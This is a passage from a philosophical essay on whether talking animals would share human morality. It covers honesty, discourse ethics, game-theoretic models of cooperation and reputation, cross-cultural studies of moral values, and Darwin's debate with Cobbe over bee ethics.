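Berstler compares the liar to someone who eats the snacks at her department's tea every Thursday but never brings any. The teas will continue anyway, but she has still wronged her colleagues.

This gives us an actual moral duty, though a slightly odd one. Speakers owe it to everyone who shares their language, not only to the person they are talking to. If a lioness lied to a gazelle in a language that both species spoke, she would wrong the other lions as well as the gazelles. The duty also covers only lies. Berstler thinks that deceiving someone with a true remark is usually wrong for other reasons, but never unfair in this way. So the lioness could truthfully say, "I ate this morning," hoping the gazelle would think she was full, without violating the duty of fair play.

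A bigger problem for the convergence thesis is that the third step is itself a moral principle, and speakers who rejected it could still have a language. The evidence that other animals care about fair shares is weak, so we can't assume that talking lions would accept that principle. If Berstler is right, talking lions would have a duty not to lie, but they might not believe they had one.

Philosophers also disagree about whether language needs a convention in Lewis's sense. Alasdair MacIntyre (1994), in *Truthfulness, Lies, and Moral Philosophers*, cited Lewis in support of a rule of truthfulness that "cannot but be accorded universal recognition". Berstler thinks this misreads Lewis, who held that speakers must maintain the convention by acting together. *Language Use Without Conventions* raises a difficulty for Lewis's own view. If French were innate, French people would have no alternative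 to it and so no convention, but they would still be speaking French. A community of kind and tolerant people could also have a language without ever objecting when someone broke its rules.

Innate French is only a philosopher's example, but an innate language is a serious possibility for another species, because many animals are born with most of their calls. If gazelles were born knowing what their words meant, a liar among them would not be failing to do her share to maintain those meanings. She might still be taking advantage of the others' honesty, but that complaint would be about trust and would have little to do with what the words mean.

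### How much lying can a signal survive?

Berstler and Williams both doubt that honesty gets much support from the common argument that if everyone lied, nobody would believe anything and speech would become useless. Their reason is that people lie constantly and assertion still works. A simple calculation with alarm calls shows how often a signal can be used to lie and still be useful.

Suppose that a gazelle hears another gazelle call "lion". Fleeing costs her 1 unit of energy and lost grazing, whether or not there is a lion. If she ignores the call, she loses nothing when it is false and 20 units on average when it is true. Let *q* be the share of calls that are false. Ignoring a call then costs her 20(1−*q*) on average, so fleeing pays as long as

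20(1−*q*) > 1, which means *q* < 0.95.

The listener should keep responding to the call even if nine calls in ten are false. At that rate, she loses 2 on average by ignoring a call and 1 by fleeing.

The exact threshold depends on numbers that I could have set differently—and they matter a good deal.

If ignoring a true call meant a loss of only 2 units, the gazelle should stop listening once half the calls were false. In general, the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the loss from fleeing to the loss from ignoring a true call. The calculation also applies only if she can't tell honest callers from dishonest ones. If she can, she will ignore the known liars, and the call will stay useful to her for longer.

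The biologist Tom Flower found that wild fork-tailed drongos, which are African birds, give false alarm calls that scare meerkats and other animals away from their food, and then steal it. Drongos also give true alarms, so meerkats benefit from continuing to respond. Nobody would conclude from this that drongos have a duty to be honest with meerkats.

A signal can keep its meaning even when most uses of it are false. If gazelles had a call for "lion", they might resent a neighbour who used it to clear a good patch of grass, but the call would still work if they didn't. The fact that the call works doesn't imply that anyone ought to use it honestly.

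### Why conversation needs more trust

A defender of Winch can reply that alarm calls are a special case because the message is simple, the danger is great and responding takes little effort. In an open-ended language, listeners often have to rely on many statements at once, most of which do not warn of deadly danger.

Suppose a lioness describes a route to distant water in ten steps, and the others will go thirsty if any step is wrong. If each step independently has a 90% chance of being true, the whole route has about a 35% chance of being right. If each step has a 50% chance, the route has about one chance in a thousand. Directions can therefore be useless at a rate of falsehood that would still leave an alarm call useful. The same is true of news that passes through several speakers, and of plans in which each animal must do her part.

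Learning a language also takes trust. Williams points out that children learn many sentences by hearing people use them when they are plainly true. A cub could not learn the word for "hyena" if adults applied it to trees just as often. But when the cub learns the word this way, it can see the hyena as well as its mother can, so there would be no point in her trying to deceive the cub. A species could meet this condition by being honest about what is in plain view, even if it lied freely about everything else.

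This reply makes it more plausible that any species with a full language would contain groups whose members mostly tell each other the truth. But the old lioness may give accurate directions because she is thirsty too and needs company on the journey. To get from reliable speech to ethics, we need some reason why speakers would come to value honesty when it doesn't serve them.

### Why usefulness may not be enough

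Williams offers such a reason. He imagines a small human society with a language but no writing. Its members are in different places at different times, so each can see things that the others can't, and they all gain by pooling what they know. For this they need what he calls Accuracy, the disposition to take trouble to get one's beliefs right, and Sincerity, the disposition to say what one believes.

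Accuracy is usually in a person's own interest, because anyone who needs to find food is better off with true beliefs about where it is. Sincerity mostly benefits other people, so everyone would like others to be sincere while making exceptions for himself. For example, a hunter who has found prey may prefer to keep it for his family, while hoping that the other hunters will tell him about theirs.

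The problem remains even among people who would rather cooperate than cheat. Each still does worst when he is honest and the other person isn't, so each needs some assurance that the other will be honest. If everyone knows that the others are honest only when it benefits them, nobody has much assurance when lying would benefit the others. Williams concludes that people have to value trustworthiness for its own sake and know this about each other.

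People can't value honesty for its own sake by pretending to. Someone whose only thought is "it is useful for me to believe that honesty matters" has no reason to be honest when a lie would be more useful. Williams therefore says that something has intrinsic value if people need, or very nearly need, to treat it as good in itself and can still make sense of doing so when they think about it. They make sense of valuing honesty this way by connecting it with other things they care about, such as honour, friendship or not being manipulated.

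This is more promising for the convergence thesis than anything in Winch or Lewis, because it explains how a practical need could lead to a moral concept. A lioness who despised lying in itself would be judging by a standard that doesn't reduce to her own interest. A pride that had to share news about prey and strange males would have some reason to raise its cubs to despise it too.

Still, a species may not develop an attitude just because it would be useful, and there are other ways to get assurance. The lionesses of a pride are relatives and meet repeatedly, so their interests already overlap. They might also remember liars very well, or lie so badly that disapproval would be unnecessary. Honeybee workers dance to tell each other where the flowers are, and they have so little reason to mislead their nestmates that a virtue of sincerity would add almost nothing. The need that Williams describes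 is greatest in a species whose members depend on each other's reports but also compete, as humans do.

Williams's argument also allows for a lot of variety. He thinks sincerity has broadly similar content in every human society, but that the values supporting it have differed with culture and history. Lions might despise lying because it is cowardly, and gazelles because it scatters the herd. They would then disagree about a lie that was brave or one that kept the herd together.

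### Honest with whom?

Pooling information within a group does not require its members to be honest with outsiders. Williams notes that people have rivals, enemies and dealings with outsiders, and that in the world of Odysseus only friends deserved the truth. He himself thinks that a murderer who comes to the door looking for his victim has no right to the truth, and that a person who lies to the murderer has nothing to regret.

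A gazelle is in much the same position when a lion asks her where her calf is hidden. By Williams's standard, she could lie with a clear conscience. The lion might hold that gazelles don't deserve the truth because lions and gazelles have never trusted each other. The argument from pooling information doesn't show that the lion has less excuse than the gazelle, though we may think so. Lions could still pool information among themselves while lying to every gazelle they met, just as soldiers can report accurately to their own officers while deceiving the enemy.

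The German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas tried to find a commitment that reaches further. They began from arguing, which is more specific than talking, and their approach became known as discourse ethics. In outline:

1. Anyone who seriously argues for a claim is trying to win agreement by reasons, without threats or tricks.
2. This presupposes that everyone able to speak may take part, question any claim and express their own needs, free from coercion.
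3. Anyone who argues against these presuppositions relies on them in doing so, and thereby contradicts herself.
4. So everyone who argues, including the moral sceptic, already accepts norms of equal participation.

Habermas went on to argue that these norms, together with an understanding of what it means to justify a rule, lead to a moral principle. Under this principle, a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could freely accept the consequences of following it. Talking gazelles would therefore have a very strong case against a rule that let lions eat them.

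The first premise is plausible. If two lionesses disagree about whether the zebra went north, and one wins by biting the other, she hasn't shown that the zebra went north. Habermas similarly observed that something is wrong with saying that one *convinced* somebody by lying.

The second premise is much harder to accept. The two lionesses have to take each other's reasons seriously, but they needn't suppose that gazelles have a right to join the discussion. If a gazelle saw where the zebra went, they would be foolish not to hear her out, but her evidence gives them no reason to spare her afterwards. The philosopher Albrecht Wellmer made the general point that obligations of rationality concern arguments, whoever makes them, while moral obligations concern people, regardless of their arguments. Habermas himself accepted, against Apel, that rules we can't avoid in an argument do not automatically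 govern what we do outside it.

The argument is stronger when the lions are discussing what is right. Suppose they claim that eating gazelles is justified, and mean that anyone who considered the reasons would have to agree. Then it is awkward for them to exclude the gazelles, who have the most at stake and will probably think of objections that lions would miss. If the lions ate every gazelle who objected, they could not honestly cite a lack of good objections as support for their claim.

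But the lions could avoid this by making a smaller claim, such as that lions have no complaint against each other for eating gazelles. They could also hear the gazelles out and remain unconvinced. Habermas thought that a sceptic who refuses to argue can't really opt out, because she still lives among people who raise children and settle disputes by giving reasons. That may be true of a lioness within her pride, but it doesn't bring the gazelles into the discussion. The citizens of ancient Athens kept slaves while debating each other as equals in the assembly. Keeping slaves was wrong, but it didn't contradict their treating each other as equals in debate.

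### Beings who can only think aloud

All of these arguments assume that speakers can keep their thoughts to themselves. Near the end of his *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), Kant, who believed that one moral law binds all rational beings, imagined some on another planet who can think only aloud. Awake or dreaming, alone or in company, they utter every thought as they have it. Kant found it hard to see how they could live together in peace or have any respect for one another unless they were as pure as angels. He added that human beings like to find out what others think while holding back their own thoughts, and that this habit tends to progress from concealment to deception and finally to lying.

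Kant's beings are a problem for Winch because they have a language but need no norm of sincerity. They always say what they believe, so they have no way to break such a norm. A gazelle of this kind might call "lion" to get the grass to herself, but she would immediately add that there wasn't one. Of Williams's two dispositions, these beings would have no use for Sincerity, but they would need Accuracy as much as anyone, since they could still be careless or mistaken.

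Beings who heard each other's every thought would probably have different rules about candour from ours. Humans can mostly forgive an unkind thought that stays private, if they learn of it at all. These beings might blame each other for having such thoughts, or make it a duty to pretend not to have heard them. They might also have strict rules about how far apart to stand. Kant may have been too gloomy about them, because he seems to have imagined people with human pride suddenly losing their privacy. A species that had always lived this way might barely mind a passing insult.

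A lioness that thought aloud could hardly stalk a gazelle that understood her, but less extreme cases are more plausible. If a talking species gave off a scent whenever it was afraid or angry, its members could lie about where food was but not about how they felt. Their rules about honesty would probably deal much more with food than with feelings.

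## Do the problems of living together push every species toward the same rules?

Lying is only one way to take advantage of a companion. A lioness can also let the rest of the pride do the fighting, push her sisters off a carcass, or leave her cubs with them and never nurse theirs. Any animal that depends on others of its kind faces similar problems, whatever its body is like. The strongest biological argument for convergence is that if these problems come from living together, the rules that solve them should turn up in any social species that can state rules.

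*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) works this idea out in detail. Its theory, morality-as-cooperation, holds that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to the recurring problems of cooperation in human social life. The problems are drawn from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The mathematics doesn't assume that the players are human. Helping relatives spreads the helper's own genes, which gives rise to family values. Animals that gain by acting together need group loyalty, and those that trade favours need reciprocity, because otherwise some will free-ride, taking benefits without giving anything back. Rivals for food or mates can avoid injury if the stronger shows its strength and the weaker gives way (bravery and respect for superiors), if they divide the prize (fairness), or if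 they leave it with whoever had it first (property).

### When cheating stops paying

Suppose two lionesses hear strangers roaring at the edge of their territory. Each can advance or hang back. If both advance, they drive the strangers off and each gains 3. If only one advances, she gets hurt and gains 0, while the other keeps the territory at no risk and gains 5. If both hang back, they lose some ground and gain 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each lioness gains more by hanging back whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), yet both gain more if they both advance than if they both hang back.

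Now suppose that after each encounter there is a chance *w* of another. Each lioness advances as long as the other always has, but if the other ever hangs back, she will hang back for good. A lioness who keeps advancing can expect 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1−*w*). If she cheats, she gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *w*/(1−*w*). Multiplying both by (1−*w*) shows that advancing is at least as good when

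3 ≥ 5(1−*w*) + *w*, which means *w* ≥ (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5.

At *w* = 0.5, the lionesses have only two encounters on average. At *w* = 0.8, advancing is worth 15 and cheating is worth 9. Members of a pride should be well above the threshold, but gazelles, whose companions come and go, might fall below it.

The calculation shows that cooperation can last, not that it will start. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nowak (2006) analyses a similar game and finds that constant defection is always stable too, since a lone cooperator among defectors only loses. Real lions also give us reason not to read too much into a high *w*, because they meet every day yet don't retaliate against companions who hang back. Perhaps they don't need to, since a lioness with cubs to protect may do better by advancing even if nobody follows her. In that case, she isn't in a prisoner's dilemma.

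Permanent retaliation is also a harsh rule for animals that make mistakes. A lioness who slept through the roaring would lose her partner's help for life. Milder strategies can forgive some failures and still leave cheats no better off than honest partners. Suppose the giver loses 2 units of benefit by helping and the other gains 6. In a long relationship, a lioness can then overlook up to two failures in three. A cheat would get 6 at most two-thirds of the time, or at most 4 on average, and honest partners also get 6 − 2 = 4. So forgiveness might be useful to any species whose members sometimes make mistakes.

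### What gossip adds

Retaliation by the victim does little good when two animals may never meet again. Animals can still cooperate through indirect reciprocity, in which they help those who have helped others.

Let a lion give away meat that costs it 2 and is worth 6 to the lion that gets it. In Nowak's model, helpers give to everyone except those they know to be cheats, and *q* is the chance of knowing another's record. When two helpers meet and each has a turn to give, each gains 6 − 2 = 4. A cheat who meets a helper gives nothing and receives 6 unless the helper recognises it, so it gains 6(1−*q*) on average. Helping therefore pays better in a population of helpers when

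4 > 6(1−*q*), which means *q* > 1/3.

In general, *q* must exceed the cost of helping divided by the benefit, a condition that *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998) had already stated.

If each lion has seen for itself how one in five of the others behaves, *q* is 0.2, and a cheat gains 4.8 and does better than a helper. Now suppose that a lion asks three companions about another lion before giving it anything, and that each companion independently has the same one-in-five chance of knowing how that lion behaves. The chance that none of the four knows is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so *q* rises to almost 0.6. A cheat then gains only about 2.4 and does much worse than a helper.

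Gossip may be language's most important contribution to cooperation. According to *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, only humans seem to use what they learn about others through gossip.

The three companions are less useful if they all saw the same incident, or if they lie. Suppose slander leads helpers to refuse an honest lion a fraction *e* of the time. Honest lions then gain 4(1−*e*) from each other. With *q* at 0.6, they still do better than cheats as long as *e* is below 0.4, so by this measure the system can survive a lot of slander.

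The simple model leaves out the possibility that lions disagree about who the cheats are. Suppose one lioness refuses meat to a sister she believes to be a cheat. A third lioness, who thinks well of the sister, sees the refusal as unprovoked and refuses the first lioness in turn. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, show that such disagreements can undermine cooperation and that a minimum amount of gossip restores it. In their model, individuals first judge others privately and then adopt the opinions of randomly chosen peers. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) gives their formula, in which disagreement shrinks exponentially as gossip increases. Each round of gossip removes the same fraction of the remaining disagreement, so the first rounds reduce it the most.

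Kawakatsu and colleagues also find that biased gossip can help or hinder cooperation, depending on the direction and size of the bias. Giardini and Vilone (2016), in *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network*, conclude that cooperation needs a large quantity of gossip, although dividing a population into groups can reduce the effect of errors. These findings don't explain why a lioness would pass on what she knows. *Explaining the evolution of gossip* proposes that individuals who spread reputations benefit because others behave better towards them. If so, other lions would be less likely to cheat a lioness known to gossip.

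### One problem, many codes

Game theory also supplies the main objection to convergence, which would look very likely from these results alone. A pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium if nobody can do better by being the only one to depart from it, and repeated games have many equilibria. According to the folk theorem, players who are likely enough to meet again can sustain almost any pattern that gives each of them more on average than the others could hold her down to.

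In the territorial game, a lioness can always get at least 1 by hanging back. Suppose a large lioness advances only every other time, while her small sister has to advance every time. The large one averages 4 and the small one 1.5. If either breaks the pattern, both hang back from then on and get 1 each. The small sister does much worse than the large one, but 1.5 is still more than 1, so she has reason to keep to the pattern. With these payoffs, the arrangement is an equilibrium whenever the chance of another encounter is above roughly 0.85.

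Exploitation is harder to sustain than the fair arrangement, which needed a chance of only 0.5, but lionesses who live together for years will easily meet either condition. We would most expect rules to develop in close-knit groups, where animals also have the most reason to put up with bad ones. Talking lions might even defend the exploitation as moral, saying that a small lioness who hangs back is wicked but a large one who does the same has earned her rest.

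Reputation doesn't lead every species to the same moral code either. A system of reputation needs a rule for how to act towards others and a rule for how to judge what they do. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* describes the "leading eight", eight stable norms that each produce nearly complete cooperation. They differ on questions such as how to judge a lion that feeds a known cheat. The lion loses its good reputation under the norm called stern judging but keeps it under another called simple standing. So one species might regard mercy to wrongdoers as wrong and another might not, and both could cooperate well.

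Evolution might still favour one of these norms. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, built a model in which selection acts on groups as well as individuals, and stern judging emerged as the robust norm. They attribute its success to its simplicity, since it combines reliable punishment with quick forgiveness. This is a possible biological answer to the objection, but someone would still have to show that most social species live under the model's conditions. Many models don't address this question. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* points out that the standard ones give everybody the same norm from the start, although experiments find that people's norms differ.

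The seven kinds of cooperation also overlap, so different rules can solve the same problem. Displays of strength, division and prior possession can all settle a dispute over a carcass. Lions who fed in order of rank would call a weak lioness insolent for keeping her place from a stronger one, while lions who respected possession would call the stronger one a thief for taking it.

### How Gauthier and Binmore choose a code

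The philosopher David Gauthier and the economist Ken Binmore each tried to explain how one code is chosen from the many possible ones.

Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), defended contractarianism, the view that moral rules are those that self-interested parties would agree to for mutual advantage. He imagined rational bargainers who each start by claiming the most they could get without making the deal worthless to the others. Each then gives up some fraction of her possible gain. Gauthier argued that they would settle on the agreement that keeps the largest fraction anyone gives up as small as possible.

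In the territorial game, either lioness could claim at most about 4.3, which would leave her sister with 1. Each gets 1 without a deal, so the most either could gain is about 3.3. If both always advance, each gets 3 and concedes 40% of that possible gain. Under the exploitative arrangement, the large lioness concedes 10% and the small one 85%. Gauthier's principle therefore selects the fair arrangement.

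The large lioness might reply that without a deal she would take what she wanted, so the bargaining should start from there. Gauthier does not let anyone start the bargaining with gains she got by making the others worse off, because he thinks rational victims would have no reason to keep willingly to an agreement that rests on force. This is the weakest step in the argument. The small sister does have a reason to comply, because 1.5 is more than 1. A strong animal might have to watch a resentful partner more closely than a willing one, but she may still gain more from the forced agreement than she loses by the extra watching.

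Another difficulty is that rational bargainers might use a different principle from Gauthier's. Suppose that two lionesses have 12 units of meat to divide, every unit eaten is worth the same, and the smaller can eat only 6. The larger could claim all 12 and the smaller could claim 6. On Gauthier's principle, they give up equal fractions of those claims, so the larger gets 8 and the smaller gets 4. The mathematician John Nash proposed instead that bargainers would maximise the product of their gains, which gives each lioness 6. If bargainers can't choose between the two principles by reason alone, two species could bargain rationally and end up with different rules about meat.

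In *Natural Justice* (2005), Binmore argued that a society's code has to be an equilibrium of the repeated game its members play, since nobody outside the society will enforce it. Fairness norms let people settle on one efficient equilibrium without fighting over which one. He thought humans choose it by asking what they would agree to if they didn't know which position each of them would occupy, an idea he adapted from the philosopher John Rawls. He suggested that this method grew out of sharing food as insurance. A hunter who can't tell who will be lucky tomorrow has good reason to agree today that the lucky will feed the unlucky.

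Binmore believed that all humans share this method because it has a genetic basis, while cultures differ in how they weigh one person's gain against another's. His theory gives less support to convergence than Gauthier's. If Gauthier is right about rational bargaining, the result should hold for any species that can bargain, whereas Binmore's theory limits it to species with a suitable history. Lions might well have developed something similar, because their luck in hunting is uncertain. Gazelles eat grass, which is either there for all of them or for none, so they would have much less need to insure one another against bad luck.

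People sometimes favour the rule that benefits them. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, in a comment published with Curry and colleagues' paper, describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another. The player who had done more thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to work, while the other thought it fairer to divide them equally. Curry and colleagues reply that their theory predicts this, because people who can choose between cooperative arrangements will prefer the one that benefits them most. They also expect shares to follow bargaining power, with equal power leading to equal shares. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it implies that the small sister would get a smaller share if she has less bargaining power.

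### Seven kinds of cooperation in sixty societies

If shared problems lead to shared rules, human societies, at least, should agree on them. Curry and colleagues tested this with the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of anthropologists' descriptions of societies. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about the ethics and norms of 60 societies, chosen to represent the world's regions and limit the number of closely related cultures. They looked for passages that presented any of the seven cooperative behaviours as morally good or bad.

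They found 962 such judgments, and 961 were positive. The exception was from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft from others as a show of dominance, although seven other paragraphs described the Chuuk as valuing respect for property. Most of the behaviours appeared as moral values in most of the societies, at similar rates in every region. Evidence that fairness was valued came from only 9 of the 60 societies, but Curry and colleagues had counted only the division of disputed resources as fairness, and not sharing in general, which the sources often praised.

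The figure of 961 out of 962 is weaker evidence than it sounds. A bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" was enough for a positive score, and the phrase "family loyalty" could hardly be scored as negative. The property category required only that people not steal "from your group at least", so a society that admired raiding its neighbours could still score as respecting property. Two authors did the first round of coding. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, at first agreed with them only moderately overall and hardly at all on fairness. The three then discussed the cases until they agreed.

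The study does provide good evidence that few societies condemn these behaviours as such. It provides much less evidence about what people do when the values conflict, which Curry and colleagues say they could not measure. The philosopher David Wong gives an example in another of the comments. Confucius and the later Confucian Xunzi both thought that sons have duties to their fathers, but Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while Xunzi said that a son should follow what is right rather than his father. Two species could likewise share all seven values and disagree about nearly every hard case.

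Other critics doubt that all of morality is about cooperation. The psychologist Paul Bloom points to the treatment of corpses and to sexual morality, and remarks that people outraged at a man for having sex with a pig are hardly upset that he is a bad cooperator. Smith and Kurzban add the ban on killing cows in India. Curry and colleagues answer that many of these rules may turn out to concern cooperation. Much of sexual morality might regulate competition for mates, for example, and the cow might be a symbol of the group. Some of these suggestions are plausible, but a theory becomes harder to refute if almost any rule can be interpreted as cooperative.

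Bloom's most important objection for the convergence thesis is about moral concepts. We see cooperation as a duty, when we might just have enjoyed it, as we do ice cream. Rats and dogs also cooperate, presumably without any idea of duty, so the need to cooperate can't fully explain where the idea comes from. Curry and colleagues reply that treating rules as objective helps people agree on them. This would make moral concepts useful to talking lions, but as with honesty, that doesn't guarantee the lions would acquire them.

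### Counting moral words in 256 societies

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the study to many more societies. They listed words for each of the seven values, such as "clan" for family and "split the difference" for fairness, and for the corresponding vices. They then used a computer to count these words in 9,653 paragraphs from 256 societies, all labelled in the archive as being about ethics. To check how reliable the counts were, they compared them with the earlier hand-coding.

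| Value | Hand-coded, 60 societies (Curry and colleagues) | Machine, same 60 (Alfano and colleagues) | Machine, 196 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Respect | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

(The machine's figures for bravery also include generosity.)

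The method overestimates how often most of the values appear. It matched the hand-coding of individual paragraphs about 80% of the time, but a high match rate is easy to reach because most paragraphs contain none of the values. For family, the hand-coders marked 138 paragraphs and the computer marked 579, only 110 of which the hand-coders had also marked. The method also can't distinguish praise from blame, so it would count "helping your family is bad" as evidence of family values.

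Alfano and colleagues argue that the errors should be about the same for the new and old societies, so the true rates should be too. The argument has some merit, but the computer detected each of the seven values somewhat less often in the new societies. Curry also worked on both studies, which rely on the same archive.

The passages that Alfano and colleagues read themselves are more interesting than the totals. The !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting, and their heroes are healers. Some Bedouin considered stealing an enemy's cattle something to be proud of. Among the Pashtun of northern Pakistan, according to one anthropologist, adults encouraged children to steal as a sign of self-reliance. Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as one cooperative value outweighing another, such as bravery outweighing respect for property. They may be right, but then a society can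 hold the rule "respect property" and still teach its children to steal.

### Sixty societies, one species

Even if all human societies agreed completely on moral rules, that would not show whether other species would develop the same ones. People everywhere share human brains, emotions and long childhoods, as well as the problems of cooperation. If surveys found that every society values loyalty to kin, the result would fit two explanations equally well: any social animal would have to value it, or humans are born inclined to favour their kin.

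Anthropologists call a related difficulty Galton's problem. Societies borrow from their neighbours and inherit customs from common ancestors, so sixty societies with the same rule may not be sixty independent cases. Curry and colleagues chose their sample to reduce this problem, though they say some of it remains. But all humans share a common descent, whichever societies are sampled. If zoologists found lionesses nursing each other's cubs in all sixty prides they visited, they would have learned something about lions, but they would not have shown that every social animal must do the same.

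Curry and colleagues don't try to separate the two explanations in their theory of morality-as-cooperation. They include both instincts and institutions among the solutions, and Bloom complains that they make no specific claims about which parts are innate and which are learned. This may not matter much for a theory of human morality, but it matters a great deal for language-using lions, which would share our problems but not our instincts.

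Researchers could partly test whether problems shape rules by comparing humans who face different problems, since their biology is much the same. If problems do shape rules, peoples who live in different ways should stress different values. Curry and colleagues predict this but did not test it. Alfano and colleagues found differences between peoples who make their living in different ways. Words for heroism were about twice as common in passages about pastoralists as in those about people who combine herding with farming, which makes sense if pastoralists have more to fear from raiders. But all the differences were statistically small, and some were unexpected. Because the measure is so crude, small differences are weak evidence either way.

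The better comparison is with species that became social independently of us, such as the insects whose workers police one another's egg-laying. *Moral Action as Cheater Suppression in Human Superorganisms* (2017) argues that whenever evolution has joined separate living things into a larger unit, as when cells formed bodies or insects formed colonies, something has had to stop the members from profiting at the unit's expense. But the means are probably specific to each case. Cells may have begun forming bodies by failing to separate after they divided. Some insect societies limit conflict by having a single queen do all the breeding. The paper proposes that humans, who live in large groups of mostly unrelated people, rely on moral feelings and on punishment by those who gain nothing directly from it.

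## How far would a species' biology change what it calls right?

Two species could face the same problems of living in groups but feel very differently about the solutions, because they inherit different instincts. Charles Darwin thought that any intelligent social animal would acquire a conscience, but that two species might feel obliged to do opposite things.

### A conscience for any social animal

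Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (1871, revised in 1874), considered it highly probable that an animal with strong social instincts would acquire a moral sense once its intellect was about as developed as ours. His explanation has four steps:

1. Social instincts make an animal enjoy the company of its fellows, sympathise with them and do things for them, though only within its own group.
2. As its mind develops, it keeps remembering what it has done. A desire such as hunger is strong but brief, while the social instinct is always present. An animal that has given in to the brief desire therefore feels dissatisfied afterwards.
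3. Once the animals can talk, the community can express its wishes, and common opinion about how each member should act for the public good becomes the main guide to conduct.
4. Habit strengthens the social instincts and obedience to the community.

In Darwin's theory, remorse begins when an animal satisfies a brief desire at the expense of a lasting social attachment. For example, a hungry lioness might finish a carcass before her sister's cubs can reach it. An hour later she is no longer hungry, but she is still attached to the cubs, and they are still hungry. If the other lionesses can tell her they disapprove, she will feel worse, but only because she already cares about the others. Darwin held that regard for others' approval depends on sympathy, so a species without sympathy could understand public opinion and still ignore it.

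(Darwin himself would not have chosen this example. He listed lions among the animals that are not social, and thought they felt for no young but their own. He was wrong about that, and a species whose females nurse one another's cubs is a good candidate for a conscience by his own argument.)

Darwin's theory explains why an animal would feel that it ought to have acted differently, but not which actions it would consider right. He compared the moral sense to the sense of beauty, since different animals admire different things. If people were reared in the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. The bees would still have a conscience, because each would feel some impulses as stronger or more lasting than others and would be miserable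 after following the wrong one.

### Would a superior bee be kinder?

Darwin had sent an advance copy to the Irish philosopher Frances Power Cobbe, who attacked this passage in her essay "Darwinism in Morals" (1871, reprinted in Stone, *Frances Power Cobbe*). She wrote that general acceptance of Darwin's theory would sound "the knell of the virtue of mankind". In a recollection from 1883, she declined to retract this claim.

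Cobbe agreed that duties vary with circumstances. We know from geometry that a triangle has half the area of a rectangle with the same base and height, but we have to measure a field to find out whether it is such a triangle. Similarly, we can't learn from the principle of benevolence what a particular person needs. Beings who needed no food would have no duty to feed the hungry, and immortals could not commit murder. (The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later made a similar point about creatures with impenetrable armour.) But Cobbe objected to the idea that the principles themselves might be reversed. She thought no principle of benevolence could allow worker bees to kill drones.

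Darwin first replied through his wife. In April 1871, *From Emma Darwin to F. P. Cobbe* explained that the principle of acting for the good of the community would still hold among the bees. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick defended Darwin in much the same way in a review. According to Stone's summary, Sidgwick took Darwin to be claiming only that different acts promote the general happiness in different circumstances. But Sidgwick also felt sure that a superior bee would "aspire to a milder solution" to overpopulation.

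In his second edition, Darwin doubted this. He said that many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing baby girls, so there was little reason to expect the bees to be gentler. Lillehammer, in *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man*, points out that this weakens Darwin's answer to Cobbe. If the bees' killing is right because it serves the community, then human infanticide would also be right wherever it served the community, which Darwin presumably didn't want to say.

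Cobbe and Sidgwick would disagree about how a talking bee would react in a year with enough nectar for the hive to feed its drones all winter. If her principle is the good of the community, as Sidgwick thought, she should be glad to spare the drones, but if she thinks that drones ought to die, she will feel guilty for letting them live. Darwin's account of conscience fits the guilty bee better, since it makes guilt depend on an instinct that the animal has failed to follow, and an instinct to kill drones needn't fade because food is plentiful. His defence of the bees, however, requires that their principle be the good of the community.

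Darwin's word "reared" is also ambiguous. As Lillehammer notes, he did not separate changes in people's surroundings from changes in people themselves. Human babies raised in an enormous hive would still have human affections, and many of the sisters would probably refuse to kill their brothers or would look for a milder solution, as Sidgwick expected. But people whose ancestors had lived like bees for millions of years might have no affection for their brothers.

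Ten years later, the science writer Arabella Buckley suggested that insects and vertebrates differ in how they care about their group. She thought ants were devoted to the community much more than to each other, while in vertebrates concern for the group grows out of love for particular individuals, starting with parents and young. If she was right, lions should find it harder than bees to regard killing a relative as a duty, though male lions seem to kill the young of strangers readily.

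### Termites and aliens

Edward O. Wilson, an American biologist who studied ants, gave a more elaborate example than Darwin's hive. His lecture *Comparative Social Theory* (1979) begins with a speech by an imaginary termite whose ancestors had grown to ten kilograms, developed larger brains and learned to write in scent. Its moral code includes love of darkness, the sanctity of the castes, the evil of workers having offspring, and the joy of surrendering one's body as food when sick or injured, since "it is more blessed to be eaten than to eat". The termite says that its principles are mostly self-evident and universal.

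People who think that moral principles hold for every rational being often appeal to how obvious some of them seem. If Wilson's termites would find it equally obvious that workers should not reproduce, then obviousness is weak evidence that a principle holds for other species. But Wilson stipulates that the termites find their code obvious. He gives them an intellect and leaves their appetites unchanged, and such a creature may be impossible.

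Wilson considered the possibility that a species can reach civilisation by only one route, which requires communication mainly by sight and sound, a brain of at least ten billion neurons, and a mammalian kind of social life. All civilisations would then be roughly humanlike, and one might derive a universal ethics by studying them. Otherwise, each species would have its own inherited set of moral predispositions. Wilson very much doubted that there was only one route, but gave little argument for his doubt.

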